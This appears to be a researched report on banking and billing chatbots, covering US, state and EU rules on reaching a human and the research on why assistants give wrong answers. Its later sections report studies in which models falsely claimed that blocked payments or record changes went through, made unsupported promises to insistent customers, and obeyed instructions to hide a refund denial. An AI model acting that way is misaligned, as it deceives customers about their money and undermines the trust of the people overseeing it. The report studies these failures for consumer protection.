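The hardest problem for fixed systems is a question that no template anticipates. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) notes that generative systems handle more varied phrasing and follow-up questions, and could explain a complex fee schedule through an example for one customer. A template is unlikely to fit a customer who is in hospital, has paid the wrong account and wants to know which fees will follow. Bank of America's chatbot for corporate clients resolves only about 43% of inquiries without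 a person, though gaps in its answers may not be the reason for all the others.

Some products use generated text when no prepared answer fits. Parlant's *Utterance Templates* describes a looser setting in which the model may write the reply if no template matches. This brings back free-form answers for the questions the company has prepared for least. It is safer to pass those questions to a human agent, as Erica offers to do, along with a transcript of the conversation.

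Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said the bank keeps its chatbot, Erica, "constrained enough to give the right answers" but will someday replace it with free-form AI, according to American Banker's *'The data has to be perfect'*.

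## The case for guaranteed access to a person

Better documents and fixed systems can reduce the number of wrong answers, but many consumer advocates, trade unions and some regulators don't expect either to eliminate them. They therefore want customers to be able to quickly reach a person with the authority to fix the problem.

The case for guaranteed access to a person rests partly on the number of conversations chatbots handle. Klarna's assistant handled 2.3 million in its first month. Even if 99.9% of them had been free of errors, 2,300 would have contained at least one.

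Studies of AI assistants in use have found that they make mistakes. At T-Tech, for example, assessors recorded errors of some kind in about 12% of consultations. Some people in the industry disagree. *Customer service chatbots* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on the subject, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told a Federal Reserve official in July 2025 that AI customer service "does not make mistakes."

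The argument about authority would hold even if assistants were always right. A customer who missed a payment while in hospital may know that the $10 fee applies and want someone to waive it. In *Where a no gets decided (Customer service)*, Neely (2026) argues that customers need to reach "someone with the authority to say yes". The CFPB suggested in 2023 that automated systems may be less likely than people to waive fees, but it cited only an article about software that sets rents. A company could let its assistant waive small fees, so the argument is strongest for unusual cases and larger sums.

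### The CFPB's 2023 report

Much of the current debate goes back to the CFPB's report of June 2023, which drew on customer complaints and a market review. The ten largest US commercial banks were all using chatbots by then. The report popularised the term "doom loop" for a conversation in which a chatbot keeps repeating unhelpful replies and offers no way to reach a person. One person complained that they had received a collection notice for a debt they did not owe, and that the chat kept telling them to log in even though they had no account.

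The Bureau also warned that chatbots sometimes give wrong answers, and that a bank could break the law if it uses one to provide information that has to be accurate. Its third concern was that a chatbot might not recognize when customers invoke a legal right without using the expected words. A chatbot that looks for the word "dispute" might not react to "I never bought this". Such rights often have deadlines. US credit card customers, for instance, generally have 60 days after a statement to dispute a billing error in writing, and someone who wrongly believes that a chat has opened a dispute could miss that deadline.

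One complaint shows why advocates want customers to have access to a person who also has the authority to fix the problem. A bank's chat service told a customer that it would open a dispute and give a conditional credit within 48 hours, but it did neither. A second chat agent admitted this and made the same promise, and two days later the customer was talking to a third. It is unclear from the complaint whether these agents were software or people. If they were people, the customer had access to a human and still could not get the problem fixed.

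The CFPB gave two reasons to doubt that customers' ability to leave companies with poor support makes regulation unnecessary. People do not choose their mortgage servicer or credit reporting company, and where they do have a choice, they usually discover how bad the support is only after signing up and running into trouble.

The report is weaker evidence about today's assistants. Complaints cannot show how often something goes wrong, because satisfied customers have no reason to write to a regulator. The complaints quoted in the report date from 2020 to January 2023, when most banks still used scripted chatbots. Chatbots built on language models are much better than scripted ones at recognising that "I never bought this" is a dispute, so doom loops have probably become less common in text chats, while fluent, specific but wrong answers have become a bigger concern.

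The report created no legal duties. In August 2024 the Biden administration announced that the Bureau would write a rule letting customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but no rule followed. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of the Bureau's staff. That year two senators proposed a bill requiring agents to disclose whether they were AI and to transfer customers to a US call centre on request. In June 2026 the California Senate Judiciary Committee described federal efforts as unsuccessful so far. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) contrasts federal inaction with the states that are passing their own laws.

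### California's AB 1609

On 28 September 2026, California's governor signed AB 1609, which its author, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, called the Right to Human Customer Service Act. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) reports that customers will have the new right from 1 January 2027. A district of the Communications Workers of America, a union with an interest in keeping people in support jobs, sponsored the bill.

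*AB 1609* (2026), whose final text GovBuddy reproduces, covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationwide and protects customers whose account address is in California. A company must not present a chatbot as human, and must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to be misled.

The main duty applies during a company's regular business hours. Customers must be able to ask for a person on every platform where the company provides customer service, by a common command, menu choice or spoken request. The company must then make a good-faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to offer a specific appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep each later hold under 15 minutes and total waiting under an hour. These limits do not apply to requests made by email, web form or voicemail.

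Legislators softened the bill before passing it. An early draft set the time limit at five minutes. The June version required a "clear and conspicuous" means of requesting a person, but the final law requires only a "simple" one. The June version also counted a company's administrative and managerial hours as business hours, while the final law counts only the hours when the company normally provides customer service. The law gives customers no right to a person at night, when an assistant is most useful because nobody else is available.

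A company that misses the 15-minute limit may still comply with AB 1609. It meets the good-faith standard if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. Violations carry a penalty of up to $5,000 the first time and $10,000 after that. Only public prosecutors can bring a case under AB 1609, but customers keep their rights under other laws, including any claim over a false answer.

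AB 1609 probably covers billing questions, although it defines customer service as help with the "sale and delivery" of goods and services and never directly mentions customers' bills. Its exemption for hospitals lists billing among the exempt subjects, which would be unnecessary if the law did not otherwise cover billing. Banks have no exemption, but credit reporting agencies do. In one complaint to the CFPB, a person spent two weeks trying to reach someone about a wrongly frozen credit report that was holding up a mortgage refinancing. If the company was a credit reporting agency, as seems likely, AB 1609 would not help that person.

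The law might not help the customer with the $80 bill either, even if the company is large enough to be covered. Suppose its support staff work from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. Eastern. They are going home when the customer opens the chat at 3 p.m. Pacific on 18 March. If the customer had asked for a person at 1:50 p.m., the company could have met the legal deadline by connecting them at 2:05, but the customer had to act by 2:00 to avoid the fee. The law would also have allowed the company to offer an appointment on Friday, after the fee deadline had passed.

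### New York City's proposed rule

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed its own rule on 20 October 2026. Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration called it the first of its kind in the country. California had signed AB 1609 three weeks earlier, but New York's proposal also regulates the quality of automated help.

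| | California's AB 1609 | New York City's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Any company doing business in the city |
| Route to a person | Connection within 15 minutes or an appointment within one business day | One step, such as "Press 0", to join a queue with an estimated wait |
| Wrong answers | No provision | Can be a deceptive and unconscionable trade practice |
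| Penalties | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500 |
| Enforcement | Public prosecutors | The city's consumer department |
| Status | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Still a proposal in mid-November 2026 |

New York City's proposed rules cover systems in which technology does all or nearly all of the communicating, including both old phone menus and AI assistants. Companies would have to tell consumers at the start that they are not dealing with a human representative, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*. California requires this disclosure only if customers might otherwise be misled.

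Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, reports that businesses would have to connect people to a human agent quickly if a chatbot cannot help. However, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a business could offer one of seven alternatives, such as an email address, a contact form or a callback within a stated time, if no agent is free or the queue is unreasonably long. If a business offers no route to a person, the city would presume that it is breaking the rule, and the business would have to show otherwise.

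The provision on wrong answers is the most relevant to billing. As Brinsa describes it, a business would break the rule if it promised customer service but "repeatedly and unreasonably" sent people to irrelevant menus or gave them unresponsive, irrelevant or erroneous information. If "repeatedly and unreasonably" also applies to wrong answers, one mistaken reply about a late fee would probably not be a violation, but the same reply to hundreds of customers might be. Unlike California's law, this provision could protect customers who never ask for a person.

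The fine for a single violation is small for a large company. However, the department can also go to court to have money returned to customers, as WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) points out. The law firm expects vigorous enforcement from the department's commissioner, Samuel Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. It also explains that the city needs a rule because the department cannot currently challenge a practice as unconscionable until it has completed a lengthy rulemaking process.

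Businesses would also have to keep counts. Chatbots Behaving Badly, Brinsa's site, lists two. The first is the number of conversations resolved without a transfer to a person, which is close to a containment rate. The second is the number involving a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. Together, these counts would make it harder to present every abandoned conversation as a success, but businesses could not tell from the logs whether a person eventually corrected the charge.

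New York City cited new research by the advocacy group Protect Borrowers and Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy, according to Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026). Protect Borrowers campaigns for stronger consumer protection, so support from a body with no position on the rule would make the city's case more convincing.

The department scheduled a public hearing for 19 November. On 17 November, WilmerHale still described the rule as proposed. According to Sundaram, Levine told reporters that the start date would depend on how many comments the department received and that companies would get a transition period.

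### European rights to human contact

European law has moved in the same direction. Directive (EU) 2023/2673 covers financial contracts that consumers make at a distance, for example on a website, and EU countries have had to apply its rules since June 2026. If a company uses online tools such as chatbots, the customer can ask for a person before signing the contract and, "in justified cases", afterwards. Most questions about fees and payments come after signing, so a customer's right to a person for those questions depends on what regulators and courts accept as justified.

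Spain's Law 10/2025, from December 2025, applies well beyond finance. It bars large companies from relying on automated systems alone and gives them a year to adapt. When customers call and want a person, companies must answer 95% of those calls within three minutes on average. Spain's time limit is much shorter than California's, but because it is an average, a company can miss it on its worst days and still comply if it does well on others.

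### Objections to a guaranteed right

Twenty-two business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the California Bankers Association, opposed the June version of AB 1609. The California Senate Judiciary Committee describes the objections of one of these groups, InternetWorks, which represents internet companies.

InternetWorks argued that the bill treated a free app, a paid subscription, a business tool and an online marketplace alike, and that the cost would lead to higher prices or fewer services. The final law partly addresses this objection by exempting services with a free option and lines used only for business-to-business communication. Its $500 million threshold also exempts smaller firms. New York's proposal seems more open to the objection because it applies to any company doing business in the city.

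Cost is harder to judge because it depends on how many customers ask for a person. Human agents stepped into about a fifth of conversations at T-Tech and 65% at Taobao. A company near the lower figure might need few extra staff, and most large companies already employ some human agents. But a company that has saved money by making its agents hard to reach would lose much of that saving, which is an intended effect of the law.

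A time limit is most expensive when demand peaks. Suppose a billing error leads 600 customers to ask for a person at once, and each call takes ten minutes. An agent can start two calls within 15 minutes, so the company would need 300 agents to connect everyone in time. With 50 agents, the last customer would wait 110 minutes. If 15 minutes were an absolute limit, companies would have to pay for staff who are idle most of the year. Under AB 1609, the 50 agents could offer appointments and finish the calls in two hours. The law also excuses failures due to emergencies, outages and unforeseeable events. These provisions largely answer the objection, but they weaken the guarantee on the days when customers are most likely to need help.

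InternetWorks also warned that the bill would discourage useful AI, because offering a chatbot to a few users could oblige a company to provide human support to all of them. Companies might then offer only help pages and forums. Under the final text, closing the chatbot would do little to avoid the duty, which also covers phone lines and other customer service platforms. A company without a phone line does not have to open one, which addresses a further complaint that online tools can be safer than calls for checking identity or sharing documents.

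Its last objection was that limits on waiting would push agents to value speed over solving the problem. This is plausible for billing disputes, where an agent may need to put the customer on hold while looking into old payments. But any target for call times carries the same risk, and many call centres already have such targets. A rule based on whether the problem was fixed would avoid this risk but be much harder for regulators to enforce.

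How much customers want a person is also debatable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee writes of AI chatbots that "everybody hates them", which is an exaggeration, judging by the satisfaction results from T-Tech and Nubank. The committee also cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. But only 28% of that group would wait more than five minutes, so a person who arrives after 15 minutes would be too late for most of them.

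### Customers who do not know the answer is wrong

A right to ask for a person works best when the chatbot's failure is obvious. Customers who keep getting the same unhelpful replies know they need help, but a customer who is wrongly told "No fee will apply. Your grace period runs through today" has no reason to ask for a person, because the answer is clear and polite.

In a hypothetical case, an assistant gives 1,000 answers about fees, and 20 are wrong. Four of those 20 customers suspect a mistake and ask for a person, who corrects it in time. The other 16 act on what they were told. Cutting the wait for a person from 15 minutes to one, or making the button to request one bigger, would not help them because they don't suspect a mistake. To protect them, the company would have to reduce errors, have the assistant pass doubtful questions to a person without being asked, or find its mistakes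 afterwards and contact the customers affected.

Checking a chatbot's answer often won't help with billing questions, although telling customers that they are talking to software might make some of them more careful. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that users need to verify what models tell them, a remark the CFPB quoted with evident unease. In the Californian case, the late-payments page would appear to confirm the wrong answer because it omits the 5 p.m. cut-off.

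Access to a person is more useful once the harm is visible. When the $10 fee appears on the next bill, the customer can complain, and an authorized agent can remove it in a minute or two. By then the conversation is weeks old, so New York's 72-hour count would not link the complaint to the answer that caused it. A missed refund or dispute deadline is harder to fix than a fee, particularly if an outside body such as a card network set it. The customer will also need to show what the assistant said, and neither AB 1609 nor the usual advice to "ask for a human" gives them a copy of the chat.

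Without better information than the assistant had, the agent may make the same mistake in good faith.

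## Why answers about fees, deadlines and payments go wrong

A human agent who has read only the late-payments page will give the customer in California the same wrong answer as the assistant. The fault there is in the company's documents, and a better model could at most detect that something was missing. In other cases the model has all the information it needs and still gets the answer wrong. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Pesaranghader and Li (2026), who work for the Canadian bank CIBC, sort the causes into those in the model, in its data and in the context of the question. They argue that a generic fix is often wasteful. If an outdated figure caused the wrong answer, retrieving the current figure works better than retraining the model.

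An assistant can make a mistake at any step, from searching for documents to writing the final message. Experiments show how each kind of mistake happens, but most use invented companies and difficult cases, so they don't measure how often each kind reaches real customers.

### Missing, outdated and conflicting pages

In the late-fee case, the search finds the late-payments page but misses the page with the 5 p.m. cut-off. It could also return a page meant for other customers, such as one giving business customers ten days' grace. The assistant would then write that the customer has until 25 March.

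Some of these failures come from how a company splits its documents for search. *Grahak-Nyay* (Ganatra, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for consumer complaints in India whose documents were at first divided into pieces of fixed length. Long answers were split across several pieces, so the search missed crucial information, while pieces containing several short answers added irrelevant text. The team switched to one question and answer per piece but did not report how much this helped. The Californian customer's company could have the same problem even with both rules on one page, if the page were split between the grace period and the cut-off time.

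Finding the right rules is hard for current models too. *RuleTrek* (2026) gave 11 leading models original rule documents from six fields and scored how well they identified the rules that applied to a case and the links between them. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 62%. The rules that models often missed included one that set the tax year, a background condition similar to a cut-off time. The test cases are far more complicated than most billing questions, which may need only two or three rules.

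A company with few help pages could skip the search and put all of them in the model's input, but pages irrelevant to the customer's question could lead to wrong answers. *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) found that irrelevant rules made that year's models less accurate.

Old pages cause a different problem. Suppose the company cut its grace period from five days to three in January but left the old page online. An assistant that retrieves the old page will wrongly write that the customer has until 20 March. Putting a date on each page did little to help in the experiments in *Stale-Document Poisoning*.

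Current models still make mistakes when sources disagree. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on office and support tasks in simulated companies in October 2026. In one task, a user asked the model to check two chat channels and then report the status of a support ticket. The ticket system listed the ticket as solved, but the researchers had planted chat messages claiming that someone had reopened it. Sixteen of the 19 models relied on the chat messages, and 47 of 57 runs ended with the wrong status. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got it wrong even in a run where it had noted that the ticket system still showed the ticket as solved.

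Claude Opus 5.5 got the status right all three times, and in one run it noted that the ticket's history didn't show it being reopened. So a model can handle such a conflict if it prioritizes the system of record, and a company could instruct it to do so. The request to check the chat first may have implied that the chat was more up to date. If so, ordinary contradictions between help pages would mislead models less often.

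A wrong figure in the input can cause a model to miss a question it would otherwise answer correctly. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, asked three small models how much of a couple's property creditors could take under US bankruptcy rules. Given only the rules and the facts, all three models answered all 69 cases correctly. They then added intermediate amounts from an existing benchmark, some of which were too low. Claude Haiku 5.5 got 50 cases right, GPT-6 Luna 66 and Gemma 4 31B 65. With corrected amounts, Haiku got 68 right but Gemma got only 64, so the extra figures may have distracted Gemma whether or not they were correct. A saved note on a customer's account with the wrong end date for the grace period could cause similar errors.

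### Answering when the documents do not settle the question

When the passages leave a gap, such as the missing cut-off time, many models answer anyway instead of abstaining.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this habit in models from 2024. They call a set of passages sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. They used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to label passages in bulk. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then gave several models about 1,450 general-knowledge questions, many of which required facts from more than one passage.

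The models abstained much less often when they were given retrieved passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 19%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 84% to 52%. Some of this drop was desirable, because the passages answered many of the questions. But when the passages were insufficient, the models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they abstained. They also made mistakes when the passages were sufficient, so better retrieval would not have removed all the errors.

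Making an assistant abstain whenever the passages fall short would throw away many good answers, since the models were right on 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient passages. Sometimes the answer came from training, and sometimes it was a lucky guess. A guess about whether a late fee applies, for example, has a fair chance of being right because the answer is yes or no. Joren and colleagues got better results by combining the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when to abstain, which raised the share of correct answers among those given by up to 10%.

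This check would probably miss the problem with the late-fee question as well. Its definition of sufficiency requires only a plausible answer, not a correct one, and the late-payments page plausibly supports "your grace period runs through today." A sufficiency check is much less likely to catch a page that leaves out an exception than one that never mentions grace periods.

### Why training rewards guessing

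*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because of how developers train and test them. The argument has one part for each of the two main stages of training.

In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. This leads to errors even if every sentence in the collection is true. To show why, the researchers consider the simpler job of sorting plausible statements into valid and false ones. Any language model can do this job if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that sorts badly must then also write false statements:

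error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − *δ*

Here *δ* is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their actual share of the training text. It is usually small after this stage. The middle term is also small when a question has many possible wrong answers, such as the 364 wrong dates for a person's birthday. If the model would sort 20% of such statements wrongly, at least about 40% of the statements it writes will be false.

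Sorting is hardest for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A company's cut-off hour is similarly arbitrary, although 5 p.m. is easier to guess than a birthday.

The second stage of training is meant to make the model more useful and reliable, but developers measure progress with tests that mostly give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 70% sure that no late fee applies will score 0.7 points on average by saying so. Even an answer with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

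They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the test's instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points, which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, so answering at 70% confidence loses two points on average and the model does better to abstain.

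On this account, guessing is avoidable. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, and one that abstained at the right moments would make few. Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, because the usual scoring still favours a guess when the search finds no clear answer. The argument is mathematical and does not show how much less models would guess if the tests changed. In most of their tasks, Sadon and colleagues told models to abstain when the data could not answer the question, but many still made claims that no record supported.

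### General knowledge in place of company policy

When a model lacks the company's rule, it may supply a common one from its training. It might write that payments count until midnight local time, so the Californian customer would seem to have nine hours left. Knowledge from training also goes out of date. Pesaranghader and Li give the example of a model that puts the Bank of Canada's interest rate at 4.25% when the latest figure is 5%.

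Models now usually keep to the material they receive. *RuleWeaver* (2026) tested them on scenarios in which five of 200 rules were relevant, and they avoided adding outside facts in 91.2% of cases. The models' extended reasoning was switched off where possible, so they might do better in normal use. They had more trouble following rules through several steps that depended on each other.

A model can misstate a policy even when the whole policy is in its input. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) reviewed simulated conversations in which assistants for a shop and an airline had the company's full rules. GPT-5, a model from 2025, misstated the rules in 17% of the shop conversations and 12% of the airline ones, while Mistral Large 3 did so in 34% and 51%. Some of these statements described rules that did not exist, and others probably came from misreading real ones.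 The researchers also used GPT-5 to judge the conversations, and it might have favoured its own answers, but people who checked a random sample of 150 of its findings agreed with 89% of them.

### Conditions, arithmetic and time

Zhou and colleagues tested how well models apply rules when they are given all the rules they need and don't have to search for them. Their benchmark, RuleArena, contains 816 problems on airline baggage fees, US income tax and basketball trades. In the baggage problems, a model gets American Airlines' rules and details of the passengers' tickets and bags, and must calculate the total cost. Problems with more bags are harder. A conventional program calculates the correct answers.

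Without a worked example to follow, the best model tested in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, got 54% of the easiest baggage problems right and 21% of the hardest. GPT-4o got no more than 2% right at any level of difficulty. On the easiest problems, o1-preview used 89% of the rules it needed and correctly applied 97% of those it used, but it still got nearly half the totals wrong because a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. With one worked example, o1-preview's score on the hardest problems rose to 46%, and GPT-4o's rose to 5%.

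Models most often overlooked rules that apply only in certain circumstances. The 5 p.m. cut-off is one such rule, since it doesn't affect anyone who pays in the morning. Models also made other kinds of mistakes. One charged both a $200 fee for an overweight bag and a $30 fee for its size, when the rules called for only the higher one. Another multiplied $146,144 by 0.24 and got an answer that was off by $20. In the basketball problems, which involve many similar rules for different situations, about a quarter of the rules that o1-preview used on the easiest cases were irrelevant.

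Later studies compared direct answers with answers from a program. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 80 of the harder baggage problems, having them either answer directly or write a short program to calculate the fee. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) of IBM had a language model translate the policy into formal logic once, in advance. For each question, a model then picked out facts such as the weight of a bag, and conventional software applied the rules.

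| Study | Model | Correct when answering directly | Correct when a program applied the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues, 80 hard problems | o3 | 37.8% | 90.8% |
| | GPT-5.1 | 28.4% | 52.3% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 29.9% | 77.9% |
| Nair and colleagues, 300 problems | GPT-OSS-120B | 38% | 100% |

Writing programs does help, but the advantage is smaller than it appears in the table. Dou and colleagues chose problems for their difficulty, and the models wrote these programs after seeing worked examples. Without examples, GPT-5.2 got 2.5% right, far worse than when it answered directly. In the IBM test, direct answers averaged 63 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the models showed little working, which probably lowered their scores.

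Programs also gave more consistent answers. Nair and colleagues rewrote each question in six ways, for instance by adding distracting details or making the passenger sound frustrated, neither of which should change the answer. GPT-OSS-120B's direct answers dropped to 27% correct, while the version with formal logic still got 98%.

Baggage fees don't depend on the time of day, so these tests leave out perhaps the easiest step to get wrong in the late-fee question. A model might compare 3 p.m. Pacific with the 5 p.m. cut-off without converting the time zones, and conclude that the customer has two hours left. A model that does convert might use the wrong offset, because US clocks go forward on 14 March 2027, four days before the customer asks. If the company's software gives the time as 22:00 Coordinated Universal Time, the model should subtract four hours to get 6 p.m. Eastern. If it subtracts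 five hours, as in winter, it gets exactly 5 p.m. and the payment appears to be on time.

### Failed lookups and old balances

An assistant with the right rules can still have the wrong facts about the account. When a lookup fails, it should tell the customer that it cannot see their records. The 2024 models that Balaji and colleagues tested often continued anyway. Some also used example values from a tool's description in place of the customer's own, such as a credit score of 700 instead of 720. If a due-date tool's description gave 20 March as an example, an assistant could use that date to calculate a grace period ending on 23 March and tell the customer that no fee applies.

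More recent models vary widely in how accurately they report what a lookup returns. In the conversations that Cao and colleagues reviewed, GPT-5 reported the data faithfully 97% of the time for the shop and 99% for the airline. Mistral Large 3 did so only 59% and 45% of the time, and it invented prices, flight details and confirmation numbers.

An assistant can report a record accurately and still mislead the customer if the record is out of date. Suppose a customer paid $80 on 17 March but the payment has not yet appeared in the system of record. The assistant will correctly report that the system shows no payment, and the customer may pay again. The company can reduce this risk by giving the assistant a list of pending payments or the time of the last update, so that it can warn the customer about the delay.

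### Claims of actions that never happened

Customers also ask assistants to do things for them. Suppose the Californian customer opens the chat at 1:50 p.m. Pacific, before the deadline, and asks the assistant to pay the bill from a saved card. The payment system rejects the request, but the assistant writes, "Your payment has gone through." The customer closes the chat and gets a late fee.

Sadon and colleagues found that current models often make claims like this. Their software blocked every change a model tried to make, and in most tasks it returned an error stating that nothing had changed. Models still made false claims about actions or records in 290 of 2,304 completed runs, or about one in eight, and all 19 models did so at least once. Typically, a model tried to change a record, received the error and then told a customer or colleague that the change had gone through. The researchers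 designed the tasks to trap models, and real systems accept most requests, so the rate in ordinary service should be much lower.

Some false reports occur because a model can send a request and a message announcing its success at the same time, before it receives the result. Sadon and colleagues did not count these messages as false claims because the result was not yet available to the model, but the messages would mislead a customer just as badly. A company can avoid the problem by holding back the message until the payment system confirms the payment.

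In other cases the assistant never attempts the action. Cao and colleagues noticed that GPT-5 sometimes promised to do something once the customer had agreed, but then did not make the tool call. In 7% of the airline conversations and 1% of the shop conversations, its statements about its actions did not match what it had done.

Some current models avoid such mistakes on refunds, at least in small tests. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had no violations of any kind in 18 runs each on refunds and orders. Claude Opus 5.5 had violations in 12 of its 18 runs, even though it had one of the lowest violation rates across all the tasks. A company that chooses a model by its overall score could easily get one that does badly on refunds.

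### Promises to insistent customers

When a customer keeps asking, a chatbot can give a more hopeful answer than the records justify. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a customer who wanted a refund for exercise bands that had lost their stretch. The refund tool had twice reported that the order was not eligible for return. When the customer asked again, GPT-5.5 correctly explained that it could not process the refund. It then advised the customer to request a manual review and wrote, without evidence, that the refund "should be issued" once the order had been reclassified. This is a fairly mild example, and a sympathetic human agent might have written the same thing, but the customer could end up waiting for money that never comes.

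Customers may also say that the company has already agreed to something. The Californian might write that another agent promised to waive the $10. Sadon and colleagues included a similar case, in which a customer claimed on a support ticket that the company had approved a 20% credit, but a linked staff record showed that it had not. In 93 runs across all their tasks, about 4% of the total, models made promises that no record supported.

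In another task, the pressure came from the company. It instructed the assistant never to admit that a refund had been denied, and to say instead that the request was with the finance department, although nobody had sent it there. A model that follows such instructions will mislead the customer, and the simplest fix is to change the instructions.

### What better models can fix

Models have become better at applying rules. On RuleArena's 300 tax problems, o1-preview got 119 right in 2024, while the three small models that Xiao and Cai tested in 2026 got between 195 and 241 right by the same answer key. The key was wrong on 27 problems because the program that produced it left out a step. With those answers corrected, the three models got between 220 and 261 right, so some of the errors in older results may have been errors in the key. Models still struggle with difficult cases, and the best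 model in *RuleTrek* scored only 60% even when it was given the right rules. But an $80 bill with one grace period and one cut-off is a much easier problem, and a good current model should get it right if it has the rules and the time.

Progress on false claims and unsupported promises is less steady. Across all of Sadon and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 had violations in 22% of its runs, compared with 37% for the earlier Claude Opus 5, but Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Assistants should guess less often if developers start to reward them for abstaining, but customers still won't get an answer when an assistant abstains.

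The other causes depend mostly on the company's own data. A stronger model may detect that two pages disagree, but it cannot determine which one the company meant to keep, and it cannot find a payment that is missing from the system of record. Sometimes the written rules allow more than one correct answer. Nair and colleagues found more than one valid total for 94 of their 300 baggage problems, because the policy did not specify which of a passenger's bags should travel free. They chose the lowest total, but an airline might not. The gap in the late-fee case is much easier to close. Adding a sentence about the 5 p.m. cut-off to the late-payments page would give the missing rule to the assistant and to any human agent or customer who reads the page.

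## How accurate assistants are in tests

Researchers have published tests of customer-support assistants since 2024. Leading models now complete more than 80% of the tasks on some of these tests but only about half on others. These scores do not directly give an error rate for billing answers, because the tests mostly check what the assistant did to a database and check less of what it told the customer.

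### How the τ-bench tests work

The best-known tests are the τ-bench family (τ, the Greek letter tau, stands for "tool-agent-user"). The first appeared in June 2024, and Sierra's *τ³-Bench* introduced the latest version in March 2026. Sierra sells AI support assistants, but it publishes the tasks so others can run them.

To build a task, researchers invent a company with a database of customers and orders, a written policy, and a set of tools for reading and changing the database. They also write private instructions for a second language model, which plays the customer. Finally, they record how the database should look at the end if the assistant follows the policy.

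The simulated customer then starts a conversation. The assistant sees the policy and the customer's messages but not the customer's instructions, so it has to ask for details and look up the account. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the expected version, and the assistant passes if they match. Some tasks also require the assistant to tell the customer particular facts.

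In one banking task from Shi and colleagues, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a credit limit increase while a dispute is pending, so the assistant has to resolve the dispute first. Many models handled the requests in the order the customer made them, which left the database wrong even if the conversation sounded helpful.

The original τ-bench covered a shop and an airline. Its 2025 successor, τ²-bench, added telecoms tasks in which the simulated customer can also use tools. *MUA-RL* (2025) compares this to technical support, where the customer and the agent both work on the fault. The 2026 version of the benchmark added the simulated bank and phone calls.

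### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the strongest model tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed fewer than half of the τ-bench tasks. When it attempted each retail task eight times, it succeeded all eight times on fewer than a quarter of them.

Models have since become much better at this kind of task. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) collected 9,876 published runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The models passed 78% of the airline runs, 78% of the shop runs and 89% of the telecoms runs.

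The bank is much harder because the assistant has to search for the relevant rules and some of its tools. Scores there have roughly doubled within a year:

| Model | Date of result | Tasks passed in a single attempt | Tasks passed in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | March 2026 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Later in 2026 | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | By December 2026 | 51.3% | Not reported |

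The first two rows come from a later update on Sierra's website. The third comes from *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a results page by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 scored within one percentage point of Qwen3.8 Max. The test launched with 97 tasks, so one point is about one task and the order of the top three means little.

Some of the improvement may come from changes to the test. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to corrected tasks and a better grader. The old grader had misjudged some conversations that went wrong and then recovered. The switch had little effect on the company's overall index, but that index combines several tests, so banking scores could have changed more.

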